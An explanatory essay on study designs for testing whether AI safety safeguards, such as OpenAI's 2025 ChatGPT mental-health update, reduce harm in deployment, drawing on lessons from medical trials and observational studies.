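# Which study designs can show that an AI safety measure works in deployment

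## What has to be shown before one can say that a safeguard works?

In AI safety, a safeguard is a measure for reducing harm from an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their outputs, show warnings, and refer users to outside help. They usually test these measures before release by offline evaluation, in which they run the system on a fixed set of inputs, with no real user affected, and score the outputs. They treat a better score as evidence that the safeguard works, but it is at best indirect evidence of what matters, which is the safeguard's effect in deployment, when real people and organisations use the system for their own purposes. Whether a measure reduces harm is a question about cause and effect, and statisticians and medical researchers have developed fairly exact ways of asking it.

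On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, including those who show signs of suicidal intent, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The update trained the model to recognise these people, calm the conversation and point them to professional help such as a crisis line. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that comes to over 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

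### Three claims

The claim that this update works could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the model's replies improved on a test set, they improved in real use, or fewer users came to harm.

The evidence for the test-set claim is good. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders scored the new version at 91% compliant with the behaviour the company wants, against 77% for the August 15 version, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

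The claim about real use also has some support, since OpenAI estimates that the rate of non-compliant replies to these users fell by 65%. This measure is closer to what matters, but the number is less reliable because these conversations are so rare that a detector which catches enough of them also flags many harmless ones. OpenAI also says the drop came as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model", so the 65% reflects all of these changes together.

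Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its follow-up seven months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports what users did after the conversation, so there is no figure for the harm claim. The follow-up reports a 50% improvement in long suicide and self-harm conversations, but only on internal tests.

Reply quality is a surrogate outcome here, an easy measurement that stands in for the harm, and better replies do not necessarily mean less harm. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. NPR reported that the chatbot had recommended 988, the American crisis line, and that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her death came before the update, so it is not evidence of whether the update works. But the update trains the model to give referrals, among other things, and a referral only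 helps if the person acts on it. Some users will call, while others will ignore the number, stop telling the chatbot anything, or move to another chatbot with worse replies. Transcripts cannot show which of these is most common.

### The target effect

Now take the harm claim and a single user. Let Y(1) be her outcome if she gets the updated model and Y(0) her outcome if she gets the old one, where 1 means harm (say, a suicide attempt within 90 days) and 0 means none. The effect of the update on her is Y(1) − Y(0). That is −1 if the update prevents the attempt, +1 if it brings one about, and 0 if it makes no difference. The target effect is the average of this quantity over a defined group of users:

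E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

A value of −0.001 means one fewer person harmed per thousand. (The notation assumes that her outcome does not depend on which version other people get. Where it does, statisticians speak of interference.)

To define the effect of a safeguard, one has to name the outcome, the period, the users, and the alternative. Hernán and Robins point out in *Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until one specifies something like 150 mg daily for five years, compared with no aspirin. The alternative is easy to overlook. OpenAI's automated test and its clinicians' review measured different effects because they compared the update with different models. The automated test used the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians used GPT-4o, an older model, and found that the update gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm.

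Each user gets only one version of the model, so nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same user. A developer can send the same message to both models and compare the replies, but this doesn't show what would have happened to the user under the other version. The target effect is therefore an average across people, which a study can estimate under the right conditions even though each person's own effect remains unknown.

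An average effect can hide harms and benefits to individuals. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, heart transplants given to twenty patients kill six who would have lived and save six who would have died, so the average effect is zero. A crisis-line referral might work somewhat like this if some users take it as help and others as a brush-off.

### Confounding, and what a coin flip does about it

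The obvious way to estimate the effect is to compare users who got the safeguard with users who did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users show signs of suicidal intent and 2,000 of them are in acute crisis. With the old model, 10% of the acute group and 1% of the rest come to harm. The safeguard is a model update that halves both risks. In total, 280 users (2.8%) would come to harm if everyone got the old model and 140 (1.4%) if everyone got the update, so the target effect is −1.4 percentage points.

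But suppose the company sends the conversations that look most serious to the updated model, much as OpenAI reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models. Say 80% of the acute users get the update and only 20% of the others do. The table compares the result with that of assigning users by coin flip.

| Who decides | Version | Users | In acute crisis | Harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
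| Routing by seriousness | Updated | 3,200 | 1,600 | 88 | 2.75% |
| Routing by seriousness | Old | 6,800 | 400 | 104 | 1.5% |
| Coin flip | Updated | 5,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 1.4% |
| Coin flip | Old | 5,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.8% |

Under routing, a safeguard that halves the risk appears to nearly double it. This is confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something besides the safeguard that also affects the outcome, in this case the severity of the crisis. The same thing happens with Hernán and Robins's twenty patients. Heart transplants had no effect on average, but seven of the 13 patients who received one died, compared with three of the seven who did not, because the surgeons had operated on the sicker patients.

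An analyst who knew which users were in acute crisis could compare like with like and recover the right answer. The trouble is with the differences nobody recorded. Random assignment deals with those as well, because a coin knows nothing about the user. Her Y(1) and Y(0) are in effect fixed facts about her before the coin lands, so they cannot influence which group she joins. In symbols, with A = 1 for users who get the update:

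E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)]

The left-hand equality holds because the outcome observed in an updated user is her Y(1). The right-hand equality holds because the updated users were chosen at random, so on average they resemble all users. The same reasoning applies to the old model and Y(0), and subtracting the second result from the first gives the target effect. Because the groups match only on average, any single trial can still put too many acute users in one group by chance, and only a large sample makes a large imbalance unlikely.

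OpenAI does not report using random assignment to get its 65% figure. The figure appears to come from a before-and-after comparison, and users in October may have differed from users in August. OpenAI also cautions that its measurement tools change over time and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### Three kinds of validity

The routing example lacks internal validity, which is confidence that the safeguard caused the difference the study found. External validity concerns whether the effect would hold for other users, models, settings and times. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what researchers use it to measure. A study can be strong on one and weak on another. For example, a perfectly randomized trial that counts only how often replies mention a crisis line has excellent internal validity but may reveal very little about harm.

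AI tests often lack evidence of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 53.4% of the articles describing them offered any such evidence. They add that alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts such as harmlessness. What counts as a good reply to a suicidal person is also somewhat contested. When OpenAI's clinicians rated replies in its mental-health categories, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

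Even when people agree on what a good reply is, the scale used to score replies can mislead. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because the link between such scores and real outcomes is unknown. Likewise, a fall in failures from 23% to 9% need not mean a proportional fall in harm. To get closer to measuring harm, Yu and colleagues tested chatbot replies to American teenagers seeking advice, then multiplied the failure rates by estimates of how many teenagers ask chatbots for such advice and how often. They estimated that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month about non-suicidal self-injury get a reply with too little empathy or understanding. They call this possible exposure, and say that it estimates neither clinical harm nor a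 causal effect. A benchmark probably can't get much closer to measuring harm unless researchers also observe users.

Safeguards that rely on detection have a similar gap. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a predictor can be accurate without its use improving anything, because the benefit depends on how people and institutions respond. For example, even a flawless detector of suicidal intent would prevent no suicides if everyone ignored the message it triggered.

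### Prospective is not the same as randomised

Studies differ in when the outcomes happened and in how the groups were formed, and people often confuse the two. The medical reporting guidance *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommends that researchers not just call a study "prospective" or "retrospective", because the terms have at least three competing uses. For safeguards, the useful sense is timing. A study is prospective if researchers record the outcomes after setting it up, and retrospective if the outcomes had already happened by then. A study is randomised if chance decides who gets the safeguard, and observational if something else does, such as the user's choice or the company's release schedule. Prospective and retrospective studies can each be randomised or observational.

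Hernán and Robins illustrate a prospective, randomised study with an imagined researcher who stands on a pavement and flips a coin whenever a pedestrian approaches. The researcher looks up at the sky on heads and straight ahead on tails. In their example, 55% of pedestrians look up when the researcher looks up, and 1% do when the researcher looks straight ahead.

The Pasitos Cohort Study, one of the examples in *STROBE*, was prospective. Its staff recruited pregnant women in Texas and Mexico from 1998 to 2000, asked about the household before the birth, and aimed to examine the children every six months from the age of six months. The study was also observational, because nobody assigned the children to their households.

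Another of the STROBE examples is a retrospective observational study. Researchers used past hospital discharge codes to draw a random sample of Medicare patients who had had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. The word "random" can mislead here, because it describes how the researchers chose which records to study, not how patients' treatments were decided.

A study can be both retrospective and randomised. Suppose a company flipped coins to assign users one of two reply styles, to learn which kept more subscribers. Two years later, a researcher uses the company's logs to compare how often users in each group clicked through to a crisis line. The study is retrospective because the clicks were recorded before it began, and randomised because the coin flips determined which group each user was in.

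The safeguard itself has to be randomly assigned. The Physicians' Health Study randomised aspirin and carotene, and researchers later used its data to link a gene mutation to blood clots. That comparison is observational because the mutation was not randomly assigned.

Random assignment, not advance planning, protects against confounding. Planning a study in advance lets researchers fix the outcome before they see any results and collect facts that aren't in any log, such as whether a user got help from a doctor. The retrospective comparison of randomly assigned reply styles would therefore be stronger evidence of cause than a prospective study that followed users who had chosen their own style, though it could only use the outcomes that the company had stored.

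### One model, one group of users, one workflow

Even an ideal study, prospective and randomised with suicide attempts as the outcome, would support a narrower claim than "the safeguard works". Hernán and Robins note that "the effect of a heart transplant" is not well defined if a patient would survive under one surgeon and die under another. The effect of "the safeguard" is similarly ill defined unless the model and the product are specified. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a single study as informative about "a specific configuration" and not about AI in general.

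The workflow around a model can affect its safety score even when the model stays the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports how six leading models scored on four safety benchmarks, with direct access and with three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work). Two scaffolds lowered the pooled safety scores by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits up a task and delegates the parts, lowered them by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 cases. The researchers suspected that this scaffold had changed the format of the questions rather than made the models behave less safely, and they ran a further experiment to test this. On either explanation, the score from direct access was a poor guide to the score with that scaffold.

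Models also change quickly. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026, so even a perfect trial of the October update would by then have described a model that was no longer the default. If a trial among adult ChatGPT users found fewer suicide attempts, that would be evidence that the update works for adults in that app. A school that used the same model in a homework helper, with no crisis-line link on the screen, would need some further reason to expect the same result.

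## What did medicine learn when trials overturned earlier findings?

In the 1980s and 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy, which replaces some of the oestrogen that women stop making at menopause, protected the heart. Observational studies had linked it to a 40 to 50% lower risk of coronary heart disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that leads to heart attacks. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because of this supposed benefit, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. A large randomised trial then found no protection and possibly some harm. Later work suggests that confounding, the usual explanation for the conflicting results, was only part of the problem.

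### The nurses and the trial

Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976, when 121,700 female nurses filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. They updated their answers every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 of these women for up to 20 years after menopause. The risk of a heart attack or coronary death among women currently taking hormones was 0.61 times the risk among women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71).

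The researchers adjusted carefully for confounding. Adjusting for age alone gave a ratio of 0.54. Adjusting for other risk factors raised it to 0.61, mostly because the hormone users were leaner and smoked less, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. A sensible reader could have concluded that unmeasured differences were unlikely to explain all of a benefit that large.

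The study was also prospective, as its title indicates, but it did not assign hormones at random. The nurses and their doctors decided who took them.

Between 1993 and 1998 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and randomly assigned them to a placebo or a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin, a second hormone that guards against cancer of the womb lining. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease. A hazard ratio is the rate of events among treated women who have not yet had one, divided by the same rate among untreated women, so 1.29 means that the rate was 29% higher in the hormone group. That was seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. The cohort studies had led doctors to expect a ratio of about 0.5 or 0.6.

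The evidence of harm to the heart was weaker than the headline number suggests. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported the final results, with more cases and centrally checked diagnoses. The ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.60 after adjustment for repeated looks at the data. So the trial left some doubt about whether the pill raised the average risk over five years, but it ruled out a reduction anywhere near 40%. The safety board had recommended stopping the trial early because breast cancers crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

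The cohort study did get the risk of stroke about right. Grodstein and her colleagues had found a 45% higher risk among women taking the combined hormones, and the trial found a 41% higher risk.

### Where the nurses' data misled

The harm in the trial came early. Manson and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.81 in the first year, so an analysis that leaves out that year misses much of the harm. The cohort analyses tended to miss this early harm for two reasons.

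One problem was the two-year gap between questionnaires. Ross Prentice, a statistician at the Women's Health Initiative's coordinating centre, explained it in a 2008 commentary, *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*. A nurse who started hormones just after returning a questionnaire was counted as a non-user until the next one. If she stopped before then, her hormone use was never recorded. If she had a heart attack soon after starting, it would be counted among the non-users.

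The other reason was that researchers compared current users with women who had never used hormones. Many current users had started months or years earlier and were already past the dangerous period. Hernán and Robins (2016) point out in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* that the women most susceptible to harm may have dropped out of that group before researchers began counting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 women start therapy and 10,000 similar women do not. In each group, 100 women will have a heart attack within five years, with or without the therapy. The therapy only makes some attacks happen sooner, so 60 of the women who start it have theirs in the first year, compared with 20 of the others. Researchers who follow both groups from the start will count 100 attacks in each, but if they enrol women only after the first year, they will count 40 among users and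 80 among non-users and conclude that the therapy halves the risk.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of imitation trials. For each two-year interval, they selected the women who would have qualified for a trial like the Women's Health Initiative and compared those who started combined hormones with those who did not. They followed both groups from that point, regardless of whether the women later started or stopped hormones, and pooled the results across intervals. A nurse could appear in up to eight of these trials.

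The new analysis, unlike the earlier one, estimated what happens to women who start therapy, as the trial had. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. The 40% protection had disappeared without any randomisation.

This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the method would have worked on its own. The estimate of 1.42 had an interval of 0.92 to 2.20, and the researchers already knew what the trial had found. Prentice wondered whether anyone would have noticed the early rise in heart disease without the trial.

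### Target trial emulation

Researchers now call this method target trial emulation. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, then use observational data to imitate it as closely as possible.

Hernán and Robins list seven parts of the protocol. Researchers must specify who is eligible, which courses of action they are comparing, how people get assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, and what counts as the outcome. They must also state which effect they want to estimate, such as the effect of starting a drug or the effect of staying on it, and how they will analyse the data.

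Writing all this down exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in a large database. In a real trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide, and an emulation must align them too, at a moment called time zero. Researchers can't include anyone because of something that happened after time zero, and they must count every heart attack from then on. The comparison of current users with never-users fails at this stage because no trial could randomly assign a woman to have already been taking hormones for three years.

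An emulation can't fully imitate random assignment. It has to adjust for every important difference between those who started treatment and those who didn't, and if the database lacks data on one of them, the emulation fails, however careful the protocol. So Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues say that the framework solves problems of design but not limitations of the data.

Researchers can partly check whether a comparison is fair by running the same analysis on an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If hormone users also appeared to get less pneumonia, that would suggest they were healthier to begin with. Researchers can also compare women who stop treatment with women who continue. If starting and stopping both seem to lower the risk, at least one of the comparisons is unfair. Analysts of AI usage logs could use the same checks.

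### The dispute over age

Some of the remaining disagreement was about which women the results applied to. The trial's participants were 63 years old on average, while many of the nurses had started hormones soon after menopause. Some researchers argue that the therapy is safer for the heart, or even protective, when women start it early.

The reanalysis of the nurses' data gave this idea some support. Its hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, but neither estimate was clearly different from 1, and the evidence that the two differed was modest (P = 0.08). Prentice replied that no such pattern was evident in the Women's Health Initiative trial. Manson and colleagues had looked at 36 or more subgroups in that trial and warned that one or two would probably look significant by chance. Hodis (2008), in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy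 in 2008*, read the trials as showing that the risks may outweigh the benefits in women who start after 60 and more than ten years past menopause. That reading is compatible with a better result in younger women.

The type of hormone mattered as well. A companion trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, and its hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.15).

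The dispute reached drug labels in November 2025, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was removing boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from menopausal hormone products. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The agency argued largely on grounds of external validity. The warnings drew on a trial of women who were mostly well past menopause, and its results could be correct for them but a poor guide for a woman of 51.

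### How often careful observational studies agree with trials

A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tested emulation more broadly than one hormone study could, using American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported the results. For each trial, the team registered a protocol before comparing outcomes, then used more than 100 characteristics to match patients who started one drug with patients who started another.

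The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the team could copy the trial's design closely and 0.53 in the other 16. This seems encouraging for careful observational work, but the team had chosen trials that seemed possible to imitate, and it classified the copies as close or loose only after seeing the results. Removing one or two outlying trials could also change the overall correlation to as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.86.

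In a diabetes trial called SAVOR-TIMI, the drug had no effect on heart problems compared with a placebo (hazard ratio 1.00). The team failed to reproduce this result from insurance records, getting a hazard ratio of 0.81. The records contain no placebo users, so the team used patients on a much cheaper, older drug instead. Patients on an expensive new drug may be richer, and claims data contain little information about income. Hernán and Robins also warn that confounding can be especially serious when researchers compare a treatment with no treatment instead of with another treatment.

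Forecasting trials that haven't finished is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the analysis to fit a known answer. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) included forecasts for seven such trials, six of which now have results. The team measured disagreement by taking the logarithm of each estimate and dividing the difference by its standard error:

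z = (trial estimate − database estimate) / √(trial variance + database variance)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to put down to chance.

| Trial | Area | Database, before adjustment | Database, adjusted | Trial result | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| GRADE | Diabetes | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 | −2.6 |
| SEPRA | Diabetes | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 | −0.8 |
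| SOUL | Diabetes | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 | −0.1 |
| COBRRA-VTE | Blood clots | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 | −2.1 |

Four of the six forecasts fell within the limit. The SOUL forecast was the most striking. The drug appeared to nearly halve the risk in the raw comparison, but the adjusted estimate almost exactly matched what the trial later found. The agreement with PRONOUNCE is weaker evidence because the trial stopped early and its interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of forecasts would have agreed with it. The COBRRA-VTE forecast fell outside the limit even though the team classed its study as a close copy of the trial.

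*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, drew on 39 systematic reviews and eight overviews and also found little or no average difference between trials and observational studies. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the mean difference on the log scale was only 0.01, yet the range for individual pairs was −0.38 to 0.39. A trial's ratio could therefore plausibly be about 0.68 to 1.48 times the database's ratio, which is enough to make a real 30% reduction look like no effect.

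Wang and Schneeweiss now propose using completed trials to calibrate observational studies. Researchers would first reproduce a known trial in a database and measure the difference between the two results. They would then study a related question that no trial has tested, such as the same drug after knee surgery instead of hip surgery, and check whether the conclusion would hold if the result were off by a similar amount. In their slides, Wang and Schneeweiss describe the assumption that the error will be similar as "untestable".

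### The arrhythmia trial and surrogate outcomes

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial revealed a different kind of mistake. Doctors in the 1980s wrongly assumed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, including encainide and flecainide, would save the lives of heart attack survivors. They knew that survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they were already prescribing the drugs before the trial.

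The investigators first gave patients a drug and checked that it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 1,498 patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), even though the drugs had suppressed these patients' irregular heartbeats.

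The irregular beats were a surrogate outcome, which researchers use in the expectation that a treatment's effect on it will predict the effect on the outcome they care about. For a surrogate to be reliable, it isn't enough that people with worse scores have worse outcomes. Changing the score by means of this particular treatment has to change the outcome in the expected direction. A simplified equation shows what can go wrong:

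change in harm = b × (change in surrogate) + c

Here b is how much changing the surrogate changes harm, and c is the treatment's total effect on harm by other routes. If the surrogate is only a sign of an underlying problem, b may be close to zero, even if the surrogate predicts deaths well. And if the treatment has another dangerous effect, c can outweigh any benefit. The arrhythmia drugs could provoke fatal heart rhythms, so a patient's count of extra beats could fall while their risk of death rose.

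The hormone trial is a milder example. After a year, LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by about 13% in the hormone group relative to placebo, and HDL cholesterol, the kind linked to lower risk, had risen by about 7%. A researcher who saw only these figures would have expected fewer heart attacks.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar disappointment in cancer treatment, from a trial of chemotherapy delivered directly into the liver's artery. A Cochrane review found that this approach shrank more tumours, but patients in the trial lived a median of 14.7 months with it and 14.8 months with ordinary intravenous treatment.

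### How common reversals are

Three reviews measured how often studies overturn established medical practices. Vinay Prasad and colleagues, in *A decade of reversal* (2013), went through ten years of articles in one leading journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than a lesser alternative, which the researchers call a reversal, and 138 (38%) reaffirmed it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues, including Prasad, later searched three journals and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The rate was lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%).

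These figures don't measure the share of medicine that doesn't work, because researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody already doubts. The definition of a reversal is also fairly broad. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list includes yearly mammography for women in their forties, based on a trial in which screened women had 17% fewer breast cancer deaths. The interval ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial didn't show that screening was useless. And the counts don't separate practices that rested on confounded cohort studies from those that rested on surrogate outcomes or expert opinion.

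Still, even the lower figures are high enough that wide use and a plausible mechanism are poor substitutes for a test. In a case on the same list that is closer to consumer technology, researchers randomised people in a weight-loss programme to get a wearable activity tracker or to record their progress on a website. After two years, the tracker group had lost 3.5 kg on average and the website group 5.9 kg.

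### What carries over to AI

The nurses' study compared groups of people who could differ in other ways, whereas an offline evaluation can give identical inputs to a model with a safeguard and a model without it. If a developer sends the same 1,000 conversations to both versions, confounding isn't a problem for the narrow question of how the safeguard changes replies to those conversations. The comparison with the nurses' study therefore doesn't establish that developers need randomised trials.

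The arrhythmia trial is a better analogy, because the test-set scores for OpenAI's October 2025 update are something like a count of irregular heartbeats. Whether fewer people came to harm depends on b, the extent to which better replies protect people, and on c, which would include users who feel dismissed by a referral and stop confiding in anyone. More test conversations would make the scores more precise but would not measure b or c.

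For some safeguards, the test measures something much closer to the harm. If a filter is meant to stop a model from printing a private individual's home address, that output is most of what the developer wants to prevent, so a test on realistic inputs is a fairly good surrogate. A test is a weaker surrogate when the harm depends on what a person does next, as with suicide, or on whether an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

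A before-and-after comparison of usage logs is much more like the nurses' study. It has the advantage of involving real users, but they aren't randomly assigned to the safeguard. When a release reaches everyone at once, exposure depends on the date, so news events or other product changes can distort the result. OpenAI's 65% estimate has both this weakness and the surrogate problem.

The parallel with the hormone studies is even closer for safeguards that people choose. Parents who switch on a safety setting for a teenager's account probably differ from parents who don't, much as the nurses who took hormones were leaner and smoked less. A company that found less self-harm among teenagers with the setting on would have to work out how much of the difference was due to the parents. It should also follow each teenager from the day the family switched the setting on. If some teenagers respond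 by leaving for another chatbot in the first week, a survey of accounts that still have the setting on after six months will miss them, just as studies of current hormone users missed women harmed soon after they started.

Medicine's statistics are harder to apply to AI than the lessons from its mistakes. We can infer little from a 40% reversal rate among medical practices about the share of AI safeguards that would fail a trial, because the practices, the prior evidence and the reasons for testing all differ. The agreement rates from RCT-DUPLICATE are, if anything, too optimistic for AI. Most of its comparisons were between two active drugs, while a developer usually wants to compare a safeguard with nothing. Its databases also recorded each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, whereas a chatbot's logs contain what the user typed and usually end when the user closes the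 app.

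## Do offline safety scores predict what happens in real use?

An offline comparison tests the same inputs with and without the safeguard, so it has high internal validity for those inputs, but it is harder to know whether the result carries over to deployment. The published evidence suggests that offline scores give some information about real use, but not enough to predict what a particular safeguard will do there.

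### What an offline result supports

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested a simple safeguard, a short reminder in the prompt. They gave 20 language models medical cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as skipping a patient's follow-up blood tests to reduce the workload. The model had to pick one of four actions, two harmful and two safe. Some prompts also reminded the model to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. The models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of runs without the reminder and 10.1% with it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 19 of the 20 models improved.

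The study produced more than 10 million outputs, but from only 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 invented templates, and the other 100 were adapted from real hospital discharge notes. The outputs provide a great deal of evidence about how these models answer these cases, but 601 cases is a fairly small sample for learning about unsafe requests in general. Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, the model gave the same category of answer all ten times. Much of the repetition therefore added little information.

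The effect also depended heavily on the kind of case. The reminder cut harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% on the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% on the cases from discharge notes, reductions of 3.4 and 22.1 percentage points. The overall reduction was 6.5 points, closer to the smaller figure, because five-sixths of the cases were invented. With equal numbers of each kind and the same results within each kind, it would have been nearly 13 points.

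The study provides strong evidence that the reminder caused these models to choose harmful actions less often on this mix of cases. It doesn't show that a hospital using the reminder would see 6.5 points fewer harmful decisions. A hospital has its own mix of requests, its software may not offer the model a list with two safe options on it, and a doctor may catch the model's mistakes anyway. The published paper calls the work a proof of concept and says that it does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems.

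The effect of AI advice can depend heavily on what doctors do with it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of AI advice in clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with the system's most serious alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those encounters. The trial found no evidence of a difference in prescribing, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful one. The adjusted odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55.

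### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers have a sensible reason to test on hard prompts. Modern models fail so rarely on ordinary traffic that a random sample would need to be huge to reveal much. But a percentage cut in failures on hard prompts can be very different from the cut in real use, because the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

failure rate = Σ (share of traffic of each type × failure rate on that type)

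Suppose hard conversations make up 1% of traffic, and the old model fails on 50% of them and on 2% of everything else. A safeguard lowers the failure rate on hard conversations to 5% and changes nothing else. A test made up only of hard conversations will show a 90% cut in failures, but in real use the failure rate will fall from 2.48% to 2.03%, a cut of 18%.

Building a test from the old model's mistakes can also make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally good: each fails on 100 out of 10,000 prompts, and both fail on 50 of the same prompts. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails all 100 prompts and the new one fails 50, so the new model appears to have halved the failure rate. A test built from the new model's failures would show the reverse.

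This may have affected the tests of OpenAI's October 2025 update. For that release, OpenAI built two new test sets, on mental health and emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The August version of the model scored 27% and 51% on them. Low starting scores are to be expected from tests built this way, and they leave a lot of room for improvement.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

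The October update is still useful to examine because OpenAI published both test results and estimates from real traffic for it. Comparing the two requires converting the test scores into relative reductions in failures. On mental health, for example, compliance with the company's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%.

| Area | Compliance on the test, August to October | Cut in test failures | Estimated cut in real use |
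|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The direction of change was the same on the tests and in real use in all three areas, and emotional reliance had the largest cut in both. But the tests showed a much larger cut for psychosis and mania than for self-harm, while the estimated cuts in real use were the same for both areas. Three pairs of numbers are too few to show whether larger cuts on tests generally go with larger cuts in use.

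The self-harm result also depends on which test is used. OpenAI reported scores on two self-harm sets that are not in the table. Failures fell by 47% on the set about users' intent and by 44% on the set about requests for instructions. All three test reductions are smaller than the 65% estimated for real use. However, the two columns may not be comparable in any row, because the tests compare two versions of one model, while real traffic in this period also reflected other safeguards, such as OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models.

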